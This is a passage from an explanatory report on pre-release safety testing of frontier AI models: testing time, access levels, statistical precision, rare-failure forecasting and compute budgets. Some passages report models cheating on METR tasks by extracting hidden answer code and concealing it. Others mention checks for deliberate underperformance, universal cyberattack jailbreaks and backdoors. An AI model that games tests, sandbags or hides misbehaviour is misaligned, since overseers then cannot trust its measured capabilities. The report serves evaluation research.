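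Most periods in the table are shorter than 20 business days, although several predate the Code. The red teaming of GPT-5.6 lasted longer. METR's access to GPT-5 is a borderline case. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before the release on August 7, but miclchen could not establish whether METR kept access until then. In any case, METR worked for three weeks, which is less than 20 business days.

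Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can apply public benchmarks and basic prompting but will often find only the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. With 20 days or more, they can do these things and also take repeated samples for more precise results. The argument is plausible and fits Apollo's experience, but the paper doesn't report an experiment comparing what the same testers found after one week and after four.

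A longer testing period requires the developer to assign staff to help the testers, and it may delay the release. It also leaves more time for the model to change before release. The developer could prevent this by freezing the model while testers work, but it would then have to postpone improvements, including safety fixes.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose specifying three things when a developer invites outside testers, including how much time they get and what access they have to the model. With black-box access, testers can send requests and read the answers, and sometimes the model's chain of thought. Black-box access can also include helpful-only versions of the model and the option of switching off classifiers. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, and lets testers train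 the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's internal calculations.

The third is information, which covers training data, the tools and settings of the released product, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. For example, a developer could simply assure testers that its own results don't contradict theirs, describe its methods and sample sizes, or share full reports with transcripts. The paper combines these elements into three access levels (AL).

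| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

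Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU Code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they know only about access that companies have publicly disclosed. Their account of AL1 is inconsistent, because they say its testers lack the time to design or repeat tests but give them at least 20 business days, which they elsewhere consider enough for both.

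Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A tester with black-box access has to ask repeatedly to estimate this, and after ten tries the standard error is still about 14 percentage points. A tester who can see the token probabilities may be able to read off the 30% after one request, though this doesn't help if the tester has chosen the wrong question. Reading the probabilities works best for short answers that the model gives without reasoning first, because otherwise each line of reasoning may lead to a different probability.

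Extra information is less useful to a tester who has no time to read it. Some faults are also very hard to find from the outside, however much information the tester has. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that time, access and information can't fully replace one another.

The main objections to deeper access are leaks and cost. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can keep the model on their own servers, limit what each tester sees and use non-disclosure agreements. They judge that developers could already provide AL2 access. They know of no case in which outside testers had white-box access to a closed frontier model, so the evidence that such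 access uncovers more comes from models that anyone can download.

### What testers received for GPT-5.6

Access can vary between testers of the same model, as it did for GPT-5.6. For the flagship version, Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version with fewer restrictions, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is generous black-box access with some additional information. The UK institute and the four red-teaming organisations saw more of the safeguards, as OpenAI showed them the reasoning of the program that monitors for dangerous requests and how its classifiers labelled each attempt, neither of which a real attacker would see.

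In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The additional information mattered because METR's main test did not produce a usable result. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR instead relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, along with the long-term trend, to conclude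 that the model was not far ahead of others.

Access also affects comparisons with older models. The UK institute could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full chain of thought but not GPT-5.5's or GPT-5.4's, so OpenAI advises caution about comparisons that rely on the reasoning.

### When a short test is enough

A short testing period matters less when the tests already exist. SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5 but got a precise score on its virology test, 52.0% with a margin of 0.3 points, because it had already written the questions and collected scores from human experts for earlier models. Experienced testers also save time. OpenAI reports that its regular red teamers build up knowledge of its models and safeguards over many launches, so they don't start from scratch with each one.

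For another of SecureBio's tests, a different version of the model would have been more useful than more time. The test has nine protein design tasks, and GPT-5.5 refused most of them so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability. OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters, but the model itself still refused. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also received a less restricted version, which set a new high on a test of evading DNA screening.

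New tests take much longer and can be expensive. Axios reports that a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, the flaws for a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of writing tasks and running models.

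The length of a test also matters less when it finds a problem than when it finds none. In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many different forbidden requests) for cyberattacks, often within hours. Those findings would be no stronger if they had taken a month, but finding nothing after a few hours would have been weak evidence that the safeguards were sound. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further red teaming to find similar ones.

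METR had the same difficulty measuring the capabilities of o1-preview and o1-mini. In the days it had for testing, it found that neither model outperformed the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two additions that made its GPT-5 results more trustworthy: an AI review of the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Both depended on what OpenAI was willing to share.

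Even a long test before release may not show whether a model has learned to hide misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might only have become better at avoiding detection. METR thinks testers can't check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need the kind of deep access to the developer's internal systems that an embedded evaluator might have.

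## What statistics says about running more tests

Testers with more time or computing power can run more test cases. How much the extra cases help depends on what the testers want to know. They can estimate fairly well how often a model succeeds from a few hundred tasks, but even with thousands of trials they can easily miss a rare failure that will happen a hundred times after release.

### How precision grows with the number of tasks

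Score each task 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the model's true success rate over all the tasks that could have gone into the test. A single score is 1 − p away from p when the model succeeds, and p away when it fails. Its variance (the average squared distance) is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If the tasks are independent, their variances add up, so the total score on n tasks has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a success rate divides the variance by n², leaving p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one, is the square root of that:

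standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of samples give a success rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. If a model's true success rate is 80%, a test of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so its margin of error is about ±8 points. The margin falls to ±4 points with 400 tasks and ±2 with 1,600. Each halving of the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The error margins for scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, fit this formula. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Gemini 3 Pro 38% (±3) on 290 problems from the main set and 19% (±6) on 48 problems from the hardest tier. These margins are one standard error, so the 95% ranges are about twice as wide, roughly 32% to 44% and 8% to 30%.

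Comparing two models takes more tasks than measuring one. If each model scores about 80% on a separate set of 400 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about ±5.5 points. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows that margin.

### Why reruns don't replace new tasks

Running an old task again is much cheaper than writing a new one, but it adds less. A measured success rate varies partly because of which tasks happened to go into the test, and partly because a model may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. More attempts at the same tasks average out only the luck within each task. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the variance of the success rate is

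B/n + W/(nk)

Here B is the variance between the success rates of different tasks, and W is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. Raising k shrinks only the second part, while raising n shrinks both.

If a model always solves 60% of the tasks in a large pool and solves each of the others half the time, its overall success rate is 80%. The variance between tasks, B, is 0.06, and the average variance within a task, W, is 0.10. A tester who picks 100 tasks at random and runs each once gets the usual margin of ±8 points. Running each task ten times reduces the margin to about ±5, and no number of reruns would bring it below ±4.8. If the tester instead used the same 1,000 attempts on 1,000 different tasks, the margin would be ±2.5.

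Reruns still help measure how reliably a model does a particular task, which matters when an attacker can keep trying. They are also why SecureBio's margin of error on its virology test is only 0.3 points, a figure that can apply only to the test's own 322 questions. If those questions are treated as a random sample of all virology questions, the margin could be as large as 5.5 points, however many times the model answered each one.

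Tasks that closely resemble one another also add less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. If 200 tasks come in families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the test is about as informative as 67 independent tasks (200 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). METR's time-horizon suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and models typically attempt each task eight times. To estimate its margins of error, METR repeatedly draws new samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and recalculates the result each time. Even with some 1,800 attempts per model, the true time horizon could often be half or twice the estimate, which METR attributes mainly to the choice of tasks.

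The same caution applies when most of the evidence comes from one test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited a selection of public evidence on AI progress and found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 results share tasks and scoring methods, so an error in either could affect them all. Costa therefore warns against counting them as 52 independent replications.

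### What a clean result says about rare failures

When failures are rare, testers often see none. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which seeing no failures would have only a 5% chance. For 1,000 trials, setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 0.3%. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

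A bound of 0.3% would still allow up to 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of trials, along with the chance that that many trials would reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate | Chance that this many trials reveal a one-in-100,000 failure |
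|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 95% |

A one-in-100,000 failure should happen about 100 times in 10 million uses, yet a test with 1,000 trials has a 99% chance of missing it. With 10,000 trials, the chance of missing it is still about 90%. These figures hold only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. If users make kinds of requests that the test didn't include, the results can't be used to put an upper limit on how often the model fails on them.

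### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to appear, but a search doesn't measure how often those failures will happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can find behaviour too rare to come up in practice, and can miss other behaviour by looking in the wrong place. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast rare failures from a much smaller test.

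The method relies on the fact that a query which produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if someone sends it again. The probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour is its elicitation probability. Two queries that both produced safe answers may have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in fifty. A tester who records only "safe" for both loses that difference. The forecast uses it in four steps:

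1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test.
2. Turn each probability into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Higher probabilities get higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through these ten points.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst one in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

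The double logarithm is there because the raw probabilities don't grow in a straight line, and a line drawn through them would eventually pass 100%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect this pattern in their scores, then test it by experiment.

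A simplified example with two points shows how the forecast works. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. The tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by 1.5, from 6.91 to 4.61, which raises the score from −1.93 to −1.53. Extending the line to 100,000 queries means two more tenfold increases. Dividing 4.61 by 1.5 twice gives 2.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 13%. Someone who kept sending that query would get the harmful answer about once in eight tries. If the raw probability had kept growing tenfold, it would have reached 100%.

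Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query is sent once. That chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the forecasts against actual results, the team ran far more queries than the forecasts used. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, the team forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions (the models before post-training). For most of this work, "harmful" meant one fixed sentence of instructions. The team could calculate the probability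 of that sentence from the model's token probabilities without generating any answers.

When the team used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, and their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was less than two percentage points.

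The direction of an error matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, did so 72% of the time and usually by more.

A fixed sentence is a narrow definition of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. So in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. For queries that rarely produced it, they sampled 500 answers. The forecasts remained fairly accurate. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But this took at least a million answers. Testers who can't see token probabilities would also need to sample many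 answers, although they could reduce the number by dropping low-risk queries early.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may answer billions of queries. They also assumed that test and real queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to what the model refuses or ordinary users find new uses for it. Developers can reduce this mismatch by testing on past conversations, as a later section describes.

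A forecast can fail even when the assumption holds. Suppose a model's safeguards are weak in one language, which accounts for one query in 5,000. A random test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none in that language, while 100,000 real queries would contain about 20. If the test misses the language, its ten highest scores will all come from languages in which the model is relatively safe, and the line will be too low.

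Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found errors like this on real prompts. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they randomly divided a set of prompts and used 250 of them to forecast the worst of the other 2,050. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They fitted the line to the 50 highest scores instead of ten, so this wasn't an exact repeat of the original method, but it shows that a forecast can be badly wrong when the number of prompts grows only about eightfold.

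Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, a game in which the model must keep a password secret and a grid with rare traps, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. A tester who can't retrain the model can instead include unusual kinds of query on purpose, since a larger random sample may still contain too few of them.

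### Errors that a larger test keeps

The formulas so far assume that a pass means success and a failure means failure. If a share f of the tasks is faulty, the measured success rate is

(1 − f) × (success rate on sound tasks) + f × (pass rate on faulty tasks)

The number of tasks doesn't appear in this formula. A model that solves 90% of sound tasks would score 63% on a test with 30% faulty tasks if it failed all the faulty ones, and 93% if it passed them all. With 10,000 tasks, the margin of error around 63% would be only about one point, but the estimate would still be 27 points too low.

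This happened with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that developers rely on. Both measure programming ability with tasks from the history of real software projects, and the model has to write code that passes hidden tests. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It later audited SWE-bench Pro as well and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro for review. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher found that 200 of the flagged tasks were broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate review by software engineers, five to each task, found 249 (34.1%).

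The faults pushed scores in both directions. Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected code that worked. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The engineers chose this second problem as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%, which suggests that automated review is more likely to miss tests that are too easy to pass. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 may also have faults.

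The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, although only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound by the two counts. Even if it solved every sound task, 8 to 14 points of its score must have come from broken ones. It may have passed those because the tests were weak, because it inferred the unstated details, or because it remembered the original code from training. At that score, sampling error on 731 tasks is about ±3 points, much less than the possible error from faulty tasks.

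FrontierMath had a similar problem, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, relays Epoch's finding that all models' scores rose but their ranking stayed much the same. It gives GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier as about 35% before the corrections and 72.5% after, but these figures come from different reports and may reflect different settings.

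Faults that affect all models about equally can make every score wrong without changing the ranking. This is a particular problem for safety testing, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, not how it ranks against other models. A dangerous model might look safe because the answer key was wrong.

Technical failures can also bias a score. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the original FrontierMath, 10 of the 290 problems in the main set failed repeatedly because of connection errors, and Epoch marked them wrong. The score could be up to three points too low, or about one standard error. On a small test, even one fault has a visible effect. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, and correcting them could add about four points to the score of a model that had solved both.

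Faulty tasks matter most when testers want to confirm very high reliability. METR has not tried to estimate the length of tasks that models complete 99% of the time. A researcher on its time-horizon work estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

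### METR's time horizon at the edge of its tasks

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol combined several of these problems. METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. The curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person would need for the task, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR fits h and β to the model's results.

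METR normally counts cheating as failure, but for Sol, which cheated often, it also tried two other rules.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each of these rules has a drawback. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such attempts left no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Running more attempts under the same instructions would not settle which rule to use, although rewording the instructions might change how often the model cheats.

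The higher estimates, 71 and 270 hours, also come from extending the curve past the data, since no task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours. After an update in January 2026, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimated times for the rest. By METR's own analysis, about a fifth of such estimated times are wrong by more than a factor of four.

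The many short tasks in the suite don't make up for the shortage of long ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique on an online forum, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 98% of the 82 shortest tasks, which take a person up to four minutes. When the curve's slope is known, the information a task gives about h is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A task that the model completes half the time therefore gives about 13 times as much information as one it completes 98% of the time.

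Short tasks can distort the result. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The original estimate was higher because a few unexpected failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it extended further into the long tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate by 40%, mainly because they included a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did very well.

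Adding long tasks does narrow the uncertainty. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But new tasks can also change what a test measures. The same update raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Costa compared seven models on the old and new suites and found that their estimates had changed by different proportions, so a reader can't convert old results into new ones with a single correction.

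Long tasks are also hard to produce. A METR researcher replying to the forum critique agreed that the shortage was a real problem and said money alone would not solve it. METR had worked with Epoch on a set of longer programming tasks, but models could do some of them before the set was finished.

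## Experiments on how effort changes measured capability

Even a precisely measured success rate applies only to the conditions of the test. A model that fails a task within one million tokens may solve it within five million, and may do better with good software tools than with poor ones. Researchers have studied both effects by changing the computing budget or the tools while keeping the model and tasks the same.

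### The AI Security Institute's experiment

Much of the evidence on computing budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report tests of 12 models on seven benchmarks, although only two of the models took all seven. In the main part of the study, they tested three versions of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks:

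- TerminalBench has tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer.
- SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath cover programming and mathematics.
- Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many subjects. The team left out the multiple-choice questions, because a model with many tries could guess the answers.
- HealthBench has medical conversations, which another AI model marks against criteria written by doctors.

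The team reused AISI's earlier results for the other two benchmarks. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must exploit software weaknesses to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

The team made three changes to the usual way of running the five main benchmarks. They let each attempt use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Once an attempt exceeded 130,000 tokens, they had the model replace the earlier work in its context with a summary so that it could continue. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but stopped it if it kept giving the same one.

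Each of the six models attempted each of the 398 tasks five times without feedback and five times with it, for a total of almost 24,000 attempts. The feedback was whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

### The curve of success against tokens

For each attempt, the team recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. From these records, they could calculate the success rate at any budget t up to the cap:

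S(t) = attempts with a correct answer within t tokens ÷ all attempts

One set of long attempts can be used to estimate a model's success rate at every shorter token budget. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. It first gives the correct answer after 0.4 million tokens in one attempt, 2 million in another and 8 million in a third, and it never solves the task in the other two. Its success rate is 20% at one million tokens, 40% at five million and 60% at ten million. These estimates assume the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may not hold if it is told its budget and can adjust its work to fit.

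If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat if its slope at the cap was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all ten models that took the capture-the-flag test were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On HealthBench, all six stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

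### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the larger one used in the experiment. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the usual budget shown is the top of that range. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, because some budgets grew much more than others.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain and spread between models (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
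|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Gains varied widely between models on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the two benchmarks with the largest average gains. The spread on each was almost as large as the average gain, so some models must have gained very little. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems, so its average gain amounts to between one and two extra problems.

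The gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because its token budget grew by only about a third. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but half of its tasks allow 15 minutes or less. The gain is larger when the comparison starts from a smaller budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rose from one million tokens to ten million.

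Scores on SWE-Bench Pro may have had little room to rise. The models solved about 67% of the tasks in a single attempt at the full budget, close to the share that OpenAI's audit suggests are sound. The experiment used only 100 of the 731 tasks, so the share of sound tasks in that sample may differ. Still, a flat curve may mean that a model has solved most of the solvable tasks, not that it can't make use of more tokens.

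A higher cap would also have made little difference to many attempts. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens.

### One long attempt or several short ones

Testers can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or divide them among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted any score above a fixed level as a success. On FrontierMath, it rose by only three percentage points, and the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts. Splitting the budget doesn't help when a proof takes millions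 of tokens and every attempt ends before the model can finish it.

Long attempts seem to become less productive as they go on. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving, but at the largest budgets, extra tokens helped less than they would have in fresh, independent attempts. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), extra computing helped on easier tasks but soon stopped helping on harder ones. When a task needed a different strategy from the one the agent started with, the agent used the extra tokens to refine the wrong approach.

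### Why a fixed budget can understate newer models

A newer model can improve on an older one by solving more of the tasks, by using fewer tokens on each, or by succeeding more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. They counted a task as reached if the model solved it on at least two attempts, which rules out a single lucky success. For the reached tasks, they measured how many output tokens the model used to solve them and how often it succeeded.

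The next table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty. The figures come from lines fitted to all the models' results, and I converted the token figures from logarithms into percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks reached | Tokens per solved task | Success rate on reached tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | 75% fewer | +22 points |
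| TerminalBench | +25 points | 33% fewer | +15 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | 19% fewer | +10 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | 49% fewer | No clear change |

Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on three of them the increase was clearly concentrated on the harder tasks. A fixed token budget can hide this improvement. Suppose an old model can solve 40 of 100 tasks, each within one million tokens. A new model solves the same 40 with half the tokens, plus 30 harder ones that take five million each. A test capped at one million tokens per task would score both models at 40%, although the new one can solve 70%.

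AISI found that harder tasks tend to need more tokens. Across 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to finish a task rose with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

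The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI calculates a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, using an 80% success rate where METR uses 50%. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Across models from the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

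These estimates are less certain than the basic finding. In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so the 2-hour figure can't describe them and may come from the fitted trend. The longest task in the set took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. To measure the strongest models, AISI may need longer tasks more than larger token budgets.

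### What the computing costs

The capture-the-flag test shows how the costs add up. It has 71 tasks, with five attempts at each and a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt:

71 × 5 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens

At an illustrative price of $4 per million tokens, testing one model would cost $71,000. This assumes every attempt uses its full budget, although successful attempts stop early. It also applies one price to all tokens, whereas developers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. The figure excludes the cost of staff, servers and writing the tasks.

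The actual bill would probably be much lower. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reports that attempts with the same cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The 355 attempts would cost about $3,550 at the average price, or $21,300 at $60 each. New test material can cost far more than the computing needed to run it, since testers may pay more than $21,300 for one unpublished software flaw to build into a test.

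Lowering the cap from 50 million tokens to 10 million would save up to four-fifths of the computing, but the models AISI tested solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets between those two limits. Raising the cap soon takes much more computing, because each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If that pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

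Testers can choose a token budget for each attempt by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to what an attacker with limited money could do. A government might pay far more for one success, so testers concerned about well-funded attackers need to test larger budgets too.

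### Feedback that real users may not have

Nobody tells a real user whether each answer is correct, so a test that gives the model this information may overstate what the model can do in practice. McFadyen and colleagues' results support this concern for some tasks but not others. On FrontierMath, the gain from a larger budget was about the same with feedback (11.9 points) as without (11.4). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The models had no tools on that test, so they couldn't run a program to check an answer.

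Even the attempts without feedback gave the models some help, because the team counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. A real user would have to know which answer to trust. When the team counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, but stayed the same on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, another AI model recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks by picking the best answer.

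How much this matters for safety depends on the danger. The cybersecurity tests always gave feedback, so they can't show how the models would have done without it. But an attacker usually knows whether an attack has worked. A real target might notice the failed attempts, though, and lock the attacker out. In biology, a novice might not discover a mistake in the model's instructions until an experiment fails, and might not know the cause even then. A test that immediately corrected every wrong answer would exaggerate how much the model could help a novice.

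### Better training, prompts and tools

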